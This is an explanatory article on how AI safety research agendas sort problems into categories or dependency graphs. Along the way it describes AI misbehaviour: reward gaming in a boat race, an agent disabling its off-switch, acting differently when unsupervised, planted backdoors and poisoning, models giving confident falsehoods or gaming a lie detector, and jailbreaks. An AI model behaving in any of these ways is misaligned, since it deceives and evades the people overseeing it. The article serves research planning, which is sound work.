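# Category Lists and Dependency Graphs in AI Safety Research Agendas

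## Research agendas and the two ways of organising them

A research agenda sets out problems a field should work on, with reasons. In AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, companies, universities, governments and non-profit institutes all publish agendas, which arrange the problems in two main ways. Some only sort the problems into categories, while others also state how work on one problem affects work on another. A reader who followed a link to a 2018 review of the field's literature asked for something of the second kind. The reader asked how the material differed from an earlier list of problems, which problems would suit a thesis, and then whether anyone had made a dependency graph showing which problems researchers must solve before others.

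*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) covers work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Its diagram connects nine sets of problems, six from published agendas and three that the reviewers inferred from an institution's recent papers. The connections it explains are mostly similarities between problems or cases where one problem is part of another. For example, what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, calls highly reliable agent design is roughly what DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lists as the problem of self-modification. Reward gaming and negative side effects are parts of the larger problem of giving a system the right goals. These connections don't show which problems need to be solved first.

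Six terms recur in these documents. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly under attack or in unusual conditions. Monitoring means watching a system for signs of misuse or malfunction. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained model's internal computations do. A reward function is the rule that scores a system's behaviour in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the system learns to raise its score. Deployment is the step at which a system goes into real use.

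### Who writes agendas, and for whom

Some research agendas state their practical purposes. *Our Research Agenda*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests and studies advanced AI, gives several: to identify the risks the institute considers most pressing and the solutions it is pursuing, to spur other research bodies to act, to attract funding to the field and to find collaborators. The institute describes the document as a snapshot of its current priorities and says it is incomplete because some methods and objectives are too sensitive to publish.

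A researcher without a topic can take one from an agenda and apply for funding to work on it. The Alignment Project, a global fund whose backers include the institute, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. The fund has its own list of research questions, and *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* also refers applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research for ideas.

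Researchers and funders may also want a ranking of research directions. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) looked at several descriptive overviews of the field and found that none tried to provide one. They feared that, without guidance, funders, policymakers and newcomers would follow the most visible laboratories and crowd out better work that gets less publicity. They listed 105 sub-areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew, of whom 53 responded. Respondents rated each sub-area's importance and tractability from 1 to 5. The importance rating measured how strongly they agreed that solving the sub-area's core challenges, and putting the solutions to use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, with a threshold of 100 lives or $10 billion. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that about $10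 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gave a score out of 25. Research on how new capabilities emerge as models grow came first, with 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. Only three people rated its importance and four its tractability, which is weak support for ranking it first, and O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional. The two statements also concern one sub-area at a time, so respondents could not record on the scale that they thought a sub-area promising only once another was finished.

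### The main documents, in order

By 2018 Everitt and colleagues could cite half a dozen agendas and problem collections, the oldest from 2014. One of them, DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), presents simple test environments for reinforcement learning, each illustrating a safety problem such as how to interrupt a system safely. In September 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that divides technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The organisers of *Safe Machine Learning*, an event at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adopted the three headings. They explain specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during operation.

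*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is the research agenda that gives the most space to dependencies. It describes 29 research directions that could help prevent human extinction through AI. For each, it gives a motivating scenario, existing work to build on, and the harm the research might do as a side effect. Critch and Krueger write for AI researchers who already have some interest in the subject, and they decline to argue that any direction deserves priority over another. However, one chapter discusses how progress in one research area helps the next, and arranges the areas in what they call a lattice.

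Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) begin *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with the complaint that it is often unclear which problems to prioritise. The four authors, from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, name four areas in machine learning (ML): robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety means using ML to address wider risks to how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks. For each area, they explain the motivation and suggest directions that researchers could start or continue within a few years.

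Several agendas appeared close together in 2025. In April, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They group risks into four kinds: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They note that this "is not a categorization", since the kinds overlap and leave gaps. The British government released the AI Security Institute's agenda on 6 May, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) by techUK, a technology trade association. The next day the institute's alignment researchers explained their part of it in *UK AISI's Alignment Team*. They write that dependencies between areas of alignment research are often hard to spot, and propose to map them with sketches of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues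 also dates from May.

The last of the 2025 documents, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), came out of a meeting in Singapore of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann, Stephen Casper and two officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority coordinated it. The document groups research into risk assessment, development and control, which it presents as overlapping circles. Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev were lead writers of the update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had convinced the contributors that preventing harm was not enough.

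Two of these documents can use the same word to mean different things. Critch and Krueger define alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves well according to someone else's values, whether those of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" only for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They note that they would class most harms from alignment failures among many people and many systems, a concern they trace to Critch and Krueger, as structural risks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines its terms in a glossary because its contributors had the same problem when they tried to merge earlier work, and it does not claim that its definitions are better than others.

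### Categories, trees and arrows

A category scheme sorts problems into groups by shared features, without stating whether one group depends on another or should come first. If the groups are subdivided, the scheme forms a tree, in which a line means "belongs to". The list by O'Brien and colleagues, for example, divides 20 categories into 105 sub-areas. A dependency graph connects problems with arrows, and an arrow from A to B means that work on A bears on B in a stated way. B may have to wait for A, or work on A may help with B in some weaker way.

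Take a household that wants to paint a ceiling and owns neither paint nor a ladder. It has four tasks in mind, and it can sort them by place:

| In town | Near home |
|---|---|
| Buy paint | Borrow the neighbour's ladder |
| Buy a ladder | Paint the ceiling |

The same four tasks also make a graph:

```
buy paint ─────────────────────┐
                               ├─ both ──► paint the ceiling
buy a ladder ──────┐           │
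                   ├─ either ──┘
borrow a ladder ───┘
```

Without the words "both" and "either", the drawing would show only three arrows running into one task, and nobody could tell from it how much of the work the household has to do. If every arrow marked a requirement, the household would have to buy a ladder and also borrow one. If any one arrow were enough, it could start with a ladder and no paint. The household needs paint and one of the two ladders, so paint is a strict prerequisite, but neither ladder is, because the other would do.

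The arrows show the order of some pairs of tasks but not others. The four tasks make six pairs. In three of them, painting comes after an errand. The other three are pairs of errands, which the household can run in any order. An ordering is called a partial order if it ranks some pairs but not others and contains no circles, meaning paths of arrows that lead back to where they began.

A topological order is a sequence of all the tasks that respects every arrow. This graph has six, because painting must come last and the other three tasks can go in any order. Each of the six includes an unnecessary second ladder. If the household treats the two ladder arrows as alternatives, it needs only three tasks and can do them in four ways, since it can use either ladder and fetch it before or after the paint.

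Cycles make a topological order impossible. Suppose the neighbour's ladder is stuck behind the household's own furniture, which is stored next door until the ceiling is dry. Borrowing the ladder and painting the ceiling now depend on each other, so no order of the four tasks respects every arrow. The household can still paint the ceiling by buying a ladder, because the job needs only one. If it needed both ladders, the cycle would make the job impossible.

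A graph whose arrows form no loops is usually called a directed acyclic graph. The AI Security Institute's agenda already includes one, which the institute's researchers use to divide a dangerous capability, one that could lead people to lose control of an AI system, into smaller capabilities they can test individually. The items in this graph are things an AI system might be able to do, whereas the reader of the 2018 review had asked for a graph of problems that people need to solve.

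The list by place shows the household which tasks a single trip to town will cover and where to add a new one, such as buying brushes. The household can also give the left-hand column to whoever works in town. The list doesn't show that painting comes last or that one of the ladder tasks is unnecessary.

The graph shows those two facts and what happens when something goes wrong: a closed paint shop holds up the whole job, but if the neighbour won't lend a ladder, somebody can buy one. It also shows that two people could run two errands at the same time. It doesn't show that the paint and the new ladder are both in town, and a task unrelated to the ceiling, such as returning a library book, would have no arrows. To find out how long the painting will take, or whether it is worth doing, the household would have to ask somebody, much as O'Brien and colleagues asked their experts.

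## How two category schemes sort safety problems

Safety problems can't be sorted by location, as errands can, so sorting them requires some other rule. Two reasonable rules can put the same problem in different groups, and the choice of group may affect who works on it. For example, a researcher who studies attacks on image classifiers will look under "robustness" and might never read the other headings.

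### The Gridworlds test

Leike and colleagues give the most exact rule for sorting safety problems. Their test environments are grids of at most ten by ten cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent observes a reward function but not a second function, the performance function, which scores whether it reaches its goal safely, as the designers want. A problem is one of robustness if the two functions are identical and one of specification if they differ, because the reward then leaves out something the designers care about.

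There are eight problems, four of each kind. These are the specification problems:

| Problem | Observed reward | Hidden performance function |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Points for reaching a goal; a button on a longer route disables the off-switch | The same points, counted only in runs without an interruption |
| Side effects | Points for reaching a goal that lies past a movable box | The same points, minus 5 or 10 if the box ends up against a wall or in a corner |
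| Absent supervisor | A 30-point penalty for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present | The penalty every time |
| Reward gaming | 3 points each time a boat enters an arrow tile clockwise | Clockwise progress around the track |

In the boat race, the agent can step back and forth on a single arrow tile, entering it clockwise on every second move. Over 100 steps this earns it 150 points minus one point per step, the same as it would earn by racing properly. The hidden function subtracts anticlockwise motion from clockwise motion, so going back and forth scores about zero.

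In the four robustness problems, the reward is correct, but the agent can still fail for other reasons. In one, an agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, but the bridge has moved by one cell when testing begins. In another, it has to guess which of two boxes holds a reward that was placed by a friend, by an enemy or at random. In a third, it has to reach a goal on an island without touching the water, even while it is still learning. In the last, it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5 points on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but the whisky makes it act at random most of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the coin.

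Drinking the whisky lowers the agent's own score, yet some learning algorithms lead it to drink. An off-policy algorithm finds the best route assuming the agent can follow it, so it ignores the stumbling that drinking causes. An on-policy algorithm learns from what the agent actually does, including the stumbling, and learns to avoid the flask. The reward contains the information the agent needs, so the fault is in how the algorithm uses it. In a specification problem, by contrast, an agent could collect the reward perfectly and still have no way to tell what the reward omits.

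Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. With some tuning, both learned to collect the observed reward quite well. They fell short of the maximum in the robustness environments and scored poorly on the hidden function in the specification environments. The researchers expected the specification failures because neither algorithm has a mechanism for dealing with them. They accept that scoring an agent on a function it cannot observe can seem unfair, but argue that real systems are likely to face the same situation.

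*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes similar tests on agents built from language models, and its tables still follow the 2017 division. They list both the hidden score and the observed reward for specification problems, but only the observed reward for robustness problems. One model averaged 45.98 points on the island and −34.12 on the lava lake, which are both robustness problems. A researcher can therefore tell from a problem's group which score to read, but not how hard the problem is.

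The test classifies an environment as built, so a small change can move a problem to the other group. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the whisky environment with a hidden function that takes back the 5 points for drinking. An agent that drinks and then reaches the coin gets 55 points on the score it observes and 50 on the hidden one, before the cost of its steps. The two functions now differ, so this is a specification problem under the 2017 rule, although the paper still labels the environment as a test of robustness.

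The rule is harder to apply outside a gridworld. Leike and colleagues note that a real system's performance function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour its designer hopes for, and that neither the designer nor the agent has access to it. Anyone classifying a real failure must first decide what the designer wanted and whether the reward expressed it.

### The third heading, assurance

Leike and colleagues left out several problems because these were harder to turn into grid environments. They include interpretability, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement) and scalable oversight (how people can supervise a system when checking all its work is impractical). These problems concern what people can find out about a system, so comparing two scores does not classify them. They fit under assurance, the heading that Ortega and Maini added in 2018.

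Ortega and Maini made modest claims for their scheme. In the passage that DeepMind's announcement quotes, they expected their views to "inevitably evolve" and thought the three areas covered "a sufficiently wide spectrum to provide a useful categorisation" for research. They did not claim in that passage that each problem belongs to only one area.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, adopted the three headings. In its definitions, assurance means that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system, and specification means that the system behaves as its designer intended. Its definition of specification is much wider than the Gridworlds rule, which depends only on whether the reward is right. An agent that walks into the lava because the bridge has moved is not behaving as its designer intended, so by CSET's definition it has a specification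 problem as well as a robustness problem.

Assurance overlaps with specification too. The organisers of the ICLR event on safe machine learning counted controlling a system during operation as assurance, which would include using an off-switch. The Gridworlds test puts the off-switch problem under specification, because the observed reward gives the agent a reason to disable the switch. Both placements are reasonable, because specification and robustness describe how a system fails, while assurance describes how people notice and correct either kind of failure. A problem can therefore belong to assurance and to one of the others.

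### Four things to do about a hazard

Hendrycks and colleagues sort problems by what the research would do about a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. The version of their paper from April 2022 has these groups:

| Group | What the research does | Problems in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstands hazards | Rare and extreme events; deliberate attacks |
| Monitoring | Identifies hazards | Detecting anomalies; making a model's outputs honest; finding hidden functions, such as backdoors and unexpected capabilities |
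| Alignment | Reduces hazards inherent in the model | Goals that are hard to specify, hard to pursue, easy to game or likely to have unintended consequences |
| Systemic safety | Reduces hazards in the wider system | Using ML to defend computers; using ML to inform decisions by institutions |

A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which Hendrycks co-wrote, connects three of the groups to a formula:

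risk from a hazard = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Alignment reduces the hazard itself, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Risk is the product of these three factors, so halving any one of them halves the risk, and halving all three reduces it to an eighth. Systemic safety, which deals with a system's surroundings, has no factor of its own.

The Gridworlds rule classifies a failure by its cause, while this one classifies a piece of research by its effect, so the two can correctly place the same event in different categories. The car industry's emissions scandal, in which some diesel cars behaved differently when they detected a test, is an example. Leike and colleagues cite it as a real case of the absent supervisor problem, which belongs to specification. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Volkswagen's part in the scandal in their chapter on monitoring,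 as a sign that there can be an incentive to evade a monitor.

Later writers have reused the four groups. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts them with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 article by Amodei and colleagues that uses a household cleaning robot to illustrate accidents. It describes the older article as concentrating on alignment and robustness, and the four-group list as widening safety to include monitoring and systemic effects. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) names all four groups as approaches to one hard problem, which covers safety, security and robustness, but its section on that problem discusses only three of them because it covers alignment under the next hard problem.

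### What changed between versions

The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues has five versions, dated from 28 September 2021 to 16 June 2022, and the groups changed between them. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), an October 2021 preview of the paper, described alignment as "steering ML systems". The fourth group was called External Safety in the December version and Systemic Safety in the April 2022 version, which also redefined alignment as reducing inherent model hazards. The abstract listed online with the June version keeps that definition, but the abstract in the PDF is worded differently.

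| Text | Fourth group | What alignment research does | Group for honest outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, December 2021 | External Safety | Steers ML systems | Monitoring |
| Paper, April 2022 | Systemic Safety | Reduces inherent model hazards | Monitoring |
| Forum post, 2022 | Systemic Safety | Reduces inherent model hazards | Alignment |

"Steering" is an activity, whereas "inherent model hazards" refers to a source of danger. The forum post explicitly sorts hazards by source, placing those that arise when a model pursues the wrong goals under alignment and those from sources other than the model under robustness. A model that deceives people is a hazard in itself, so honesty fits under alignment by this definition. The April version of the paper already used the new definition but still listed honesty under monitoring.

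Hendrycks kept the new placement in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), written with Mantas Mazeika. Its table of problems lists honest AI under alignment, along with power aversion (discouraging models from gaining more power than they need), moral decision-making, and value clarification (building systems that can do research in moral philosophy).

Another problem, proxy gaming, left the list altogether. In proxy gaming, a system scores well on a stand-in for a goal without achieving the goal, as the boat does. The April paper discusses it under alignment. The forum post describes it as "not clearly an area in its own right", and as a combination of adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the detection of unexpected functions, applied to systems that make a series of decisions. This moves it from alignment to robustness and monitoring.

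The texts' purposes may explain some of these differences. Hendrycks and his co-author say that the paper was for an academic audience, and that the post covers many of the same areas with the aim of preventing an existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity or permanently cut off its potential. They also say that the post is not a complete list of safety problems. Still, anyone who cites "the alignment problems" from this scheme has to specify which text they mean.

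### An agent that exploits a learned reward

Engineers often can't write down a rule for good work, so they train a model to predict how people would rate the work and use the predictions as a reward. Suppose an agent finds answers that this reward model rates highly but people would not. Under the Gridworlds test, this is a specification problem, because the reward the agent observes differs from what people want.

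The answer changes if we apply the test to the reward model instead of the agent. The reward model was meant to reproduce people's ratings, which was the right target, but it failed on strange inputs that the agent sought out, so this is a robustness problem. If the raters made mistakes and the model copied them, the target was wrong, and it is a specification problem again.

The four-group list allows the same choice. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the case under alignment but compare the agent's search for errors to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make a model fail. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the same case to motivate work on adversarial robustness, and argue that a model of human values would be safe to optimise if it were fully robust to attack. That follows only if the model represents those values correctly, because a robust model can still reproduce a rater's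 mistakes. The case could also go under monitoring, since a detector might notice that an agent is over-optimising its score.

The three placements call for different skills. Someone who treats the case as a specification problem will try to give the agent better information about what people want. Leike and colleagues mention agents that ask a person when the intention behind a reward is unclear, and agents that learn about one state's reward while in another, which makes false readings easier to detect. Someone who treats it as a robustness problem will attack the reward model to find loopholes and train it to resist them. A specialist in anomaly detection will monitor the agent without changing the reward.

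The fields also differ in size. The forum post rates how neglected each area is from one dot to three, with three the most neglected. Adversarial robustness gets one dot because many researchers work on it, though few academics have the computing power to study large systems. Anomaly detection gets two. Moral decision-making, the alignment topic that deals most directly with what goals a system should have, gets three because only a handful of people worked on it. If the flawed reward were classed as a robustness problem, it would go to the largest of these groups, but that group's usual methods would not correct a target that was wrong from the start.

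### A hidden backdoor

A backdoor, which the 2022 texts call a trojan, is harmful behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a secret trigger occurs. Under the Gridworlds test, two backdoors with the same trigger and the same harmful behaviour can belong to different groups, depending on how the attacker planted them. If the attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data, the model learns from a signal that differs from what its designers want, so the backdoor is a specification problem. If the attacker edits the finished model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, the backdoor is a robustness problem, because the training signal was correct and something else damaged the system, as the whisky did.

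Backdoors are simpler to place in the 2018 scheme, because inspecting a model for a backdoor before deployment is assurance however the backdoor got in. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly put backdoors under monitoring, next to unexpected capabilities, because both are model functions that developers don't know about. They distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples by timing, since attackers insert backdoors during training but create adversarial examples once the model exists.

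The definitions in the forum post would also allow the hazard to go under robustness, because it comes from an outside attacker, or under systemic safety, the only category in the list that includes computer security. An attacker might upload poisoned text or images to a public website where developers collect training data, or compromise a model that many others are based on, and preventing this is partly a matter of computer security.

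Under the monitoring label, work on backdoors goes to people who build detectors. Hendrycks and colleagues propose contests in which researchers act as both attackers and auditors. They also propose methods to remove a backdoor or reconstruct a clean dataset from a model. Under systemic safety, the work might fall to security staff who control where data and models come from.

The forum post also gives a reason for putting the topic on a safety list. Research on trojans was about five years old and not usually associated with AI safety, so the writers saw a chance to direct it towards the case that worries them most, a model that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. The main objection they note is that backdoors planted by researchers may not resemble behaviour that a model conceals but nobody planted, and a detector for one may miss the other.

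### A model that misstates its beliefs

A model misstates its beliefs when its output contradicts what it internally represents as true. Suppose people rate a model's answers, and in training it learns that confident falsehoods earn higher ratings than admissions of doubt. The observed reward is approval, but people want an accurate account, so this is a specification problem under the Gridworlds test. It is also an assurance problem by CSET's definition, because operators can't easily understand a system that gives them a false account of itself.

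Hendrycks and his co-author describe honest AI as two tasks. The first is to find out what a model holds to be true, perhaps by analysing its internal representations, and the second is to create models that output only what they hold to be true. A lie detector reduces exposure to a dishonest model without making it honest, so by the formula it belongs to monitoring. Training that makes a model honest reduces the hazard, so it belongs to alignment. Each of the two placements is therefore correct for one of the tasks.

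Reading a model's internal representations and training a model to be honest need different researchers. The first is much like the work of a specialist in interpretability, which the 2022 texts call transparency and list under monitoring. The second requires changing how the model learns, and a reliable detector to check the result.

The forum post also lists calibration, which means making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, under monitoring. It gives calibration one dot for neglectedness because many people already worked on it, and gives honesty, a new area, three. Both topics concern whether people can trust what a model reports about itself, but the post puts honesty under alignment, so a calibration specialist who reads only the monitoring part will miss an area that was short of people.

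## What it means for one problem to depend on another

Training a model to be honest seems to depend on having a lie detector, but this could mean several things. Researchers might be unable to train an honest model without a detector, or the detector might only save them time. They might use its readings as a training signal, or use it afterwards to check whether the training worked. They might also manage without it, while their company refuses to release the model until a detector can watch it in use. An arrow from detector to training fits all five cases, so it needs a label:

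| Relation | What "B depends on A" means | What happens if work on A stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Nobody can solve B without solving A | B stays unsolved |
| Help | A makes B easier | B takes longer or costs more |
| Input | A produces something that work on B uses, such as data or a model | Researchers on B need another source or a rough substitute |
| Evidence | A shows whether anyone has solved B | Someone may have solved B, but nobody can tell |
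| Deployment need | A must be ready before anyone puts B into use | B works in the laboratory and stays there |

### An example and a counterexample of each

The strongest of these claims is that one problem is a prerequisite for another. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Nobody can prove that a chatbot obeys this rule without a reliable way to read its beliefs, so reading beliefs is a prerequisite for the proof. Not every guarantee requires people to understand how a model works, though. If engineers can prove that a system's outputs meet a safety requirement, the guarantee holds even when nobody can interpret the system.

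Interpretability can still help with verification, because engineers often verify a simplified description of an AI component instead of the component itself, and their tools work better when that description is modular and easy to interpret. The arrows in Critch and Krueger's lattice represent this kind of help.

Progress on one problem doesn't always help with a similar one. Adversarial robustness includes making both image classifiers and language models resist attacks. Hendrycks and his co-author argued in 2022 that images were a good place to study defences, because the attacks on them were stronger. But they also criticised the field because little knowledge seemed to pass between work on images and work on text.

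Dalrymple and colleagues describe a scheme for automating mathematical proof in which two models provide inputs to each other. One translates mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language, and the other tries to prove the translated statements. The prover in turn supplies the translator with training examples, because a statement that the prover can prove, and that is useful in proving others, is probably a correct translation.

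These two arrows form a loop. If both were strict prerequisites, the loop would stop the work, as when the household's ladder was stuck behind the furniture. But here the researchers can start from a few translations that people have already checked, and the two models can then improve together.

A safety rule for a whole system does not always depend on rules for its parts. Engineers can state formally what it means for a self-driving car to be safe even when they can't formalise what it means to detect a pedestrian correctly.

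Research on backdoors can provide evidence about whether interpretability tools work. One researcher hides a function in a model, and a colleague tries to find it with the tools. The first researcher knows what was hidden and can check the colleague's answer. Hendrycks and his co-author mention passing this test as a goal that researchers in the field had set themselves but had not met by 2022.

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, does not give good evidence that a model is free of backdoors, because an adversary can plant one that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Red-teaming can also miss faults that nobody planted. Users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

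Using the solution to one problem to solve another can make it unreliable as evidence that the second problem is solved. If researchers train a model on a lie detector's readings, the model may learn to satisfy the detector without becoming honest, so the detector no longer shows whether the training worked. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

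A deployment need delays a system's release but not the research. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a system in use and disabling it if the assumptions behind its guarantee stop holding. Disabling the controller of a moving car is unsafe unless a trustworthy backup takes over, so the car needs that backup before it goes on the road. Engineers can design the two controllers in either order. An AI system that only adds proofs to a library of formal mathematics doesn't need a backup, because switching it off puts nobody in danger.

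### A guarantee that needs three parts

Sometimes solving one problem is useful only if others are solved too, as in the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that it will always meet a safety requirement or an upper limit on the probability that it will not. Three components together produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

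One of their examples is a system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may make. The specification requires it to reject sequences that people could use to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The verifier checks that the risk from a sequence stays below a set limit.

Without the specification, the verifier has nothing to check. Without the world model, it can check only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, it could confirm that the system rejects every sequence on a given list, but not that a sequence missing from the list is harmless. Without the verifier, the laboratory has a careful description of safety but no assurance that its system fits it. A research group that perfected one component therefore could not offer a guarantee until others supplied the remaining two.

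The world model and the specification depend on each other. A specification can't forbid disease if the world model can't represent it, and how detailed the world model must be depends on what the specification mentions. A more abstract model can make some specifications easier to write and verify, but its predictions may be less accurate. People working on the two components have to agree on the level of detail before either group can make much progress.

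Even a correct safety proof depends on an accurate world model. Suppose engineers have proved that a system will behave safely for n steps if the world model is right, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the system will then be safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000 steps.

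"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" allows one exception to its requirement for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It ranks world models from Level 0 to Level 5, and Level 5 has no world model because the specification must hold in every possible world. This requirement is extremely demanding, and the paper suggests it might be suitable for a system's sensors but not for its dealings with society.

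They also argue that partial successes would be useful. Verified sensors, remote off-switches and chips that work only in permitted places may be feasible even if the most ambitious guarantees are not. Each of these projects is a small version of the whole scheme, with a specification and a world model simple enough for engineers to finish, so they don't show that one component is useful alone.

### Dependencies that hold under one plan

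Dalrymple and colleagues describe another possible route to a guarantee. Researchers could use automated interpretability tools to extract an understandable policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a trained model, then prove directly that the policy is safe. This route doesn't use a world model separate from the policy. Interpretability is a prerequisite for this route, whereas it is only helpful under the original plan.

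They suspect that the world model will often be easier to build, since the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. But they accept that this is an empirical question and that the answer may differ between fields. If it does, a graph for driving and a graph for medical advice could have different arrows even though both lead to "a proof of safety".

Some dependencies hold under both plans. One objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This supports drawing an arrow to any proof of safety from "correct assumptions about the world", but not from "a separate mathematical model of the world", which researchers need only under the first plan.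 Unless the arrow is labeled with the plan, a reader may mistake a group's strategy for a property of the problem.

### The same chances in three structures

Suppose a plan has three subproblems, and researchers have a 0.9 chance of solving the easy one, 0.5 the medium one and 0.2 the hard one. A funder can raise any one of these chances by 0.1. The best one to raise depends on how the subproblems combine.

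If the plan needs all three subproblems solved, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09. If solving any one is enough, the plan fails only when all three fail, so its chance of success is 1 − (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.96. If the plan needs the easy one and at least one of the others, its chance of success is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54.

| Structure | Chance of success | Gain from raising the easy one to 1.0 | Gain from raising the middling one to 0.6 | Gain from raising the hard one to 0.3 |
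|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.018 | **0.045** |
| Any one enough | 0.96 | **0.04** | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| The easy one and either of the others | 0.54 | 0.06 | **0.072** | 0.045 |

The three starting chances are the same in every row, but the best subproblem to fund is different in each. When the plan needs all three solved, progress on one matters only if the other two succeed. The best choice is therefore the hard one, because the other two are the pair most likely to succeed (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45). When solving any one is enough, progress matters only if the other two fail. The best choice is then the easy one, because the other two are the pair most likely to fail (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4).

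The table assumes that each step of 0.1 takes the same amount of work. In practice, removing the last doubt about an easy problem may take more work than making a little progress on a hard one.

It also assumes that the chances are independent, so that success on one subproblem doesn't change the chances on the others. If anyone who solves the hard subproblem also solves the middling one, and anyone who solves the middling one also solves the easy one, a plan that needs all three has a 0.2 chance of success, not 0.09, and raising the chance on the easy subproblem doesn't help. A plan that needs any one has a 0.9 chance, not 0.96. If success on the hard subproblem ruled out success on the middling one, a plan that needed all three would have no chance, and raising any single chance would not change that.

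Engineers make the same assumption when they add backups. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses. Two sensors that each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times would then both miss it once in a million times. If they miss obstacles for the same reason, such as thick fog, they could both miss it close to once in 1,000 times.

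*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* presents robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety as "defense in depth", in which one layer of protection catches what another misses. This resembles the case where success on any one problem is enough. But Hendrycks and Mazeika also write that hazards are "neither isolated nor independent", so multiplying the layers' failure rates could make the protection look much better than it is. They add that the multiplication sign in the risk formula "merely indicates interaction", so halving one factor need not halve the risk.

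### Critch's ratings of ten areas

A rating of one research area has to average over what happens in the others. In the plan that needs all three subproblems, improving the odds of solving the hard one adds 0.1 to the plan's chance of success if the other two are solved, and nothing if either isn't. The probability that both others are solved is 0.45, so the average gain is 0.045. A subproblem that always added 0.045, whatever happened elsewhere, would get the same rating.

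Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* does not rank its research directions. But in a 2020 forum post that grew out of two years' work on the report, Critch gave ten existing research areas scores out of ten, which he called "entirely subjective".

Critch scored each area on three qualities. Helpfulness is how much the likely results of research in the area would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, given that other people may use those results for other purposes. Educational value is how much more effective a researcher with this aim would become by studying or working in the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks necessary, regardless of how fashionable the area is.

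| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Reinforcement learning with several agents | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
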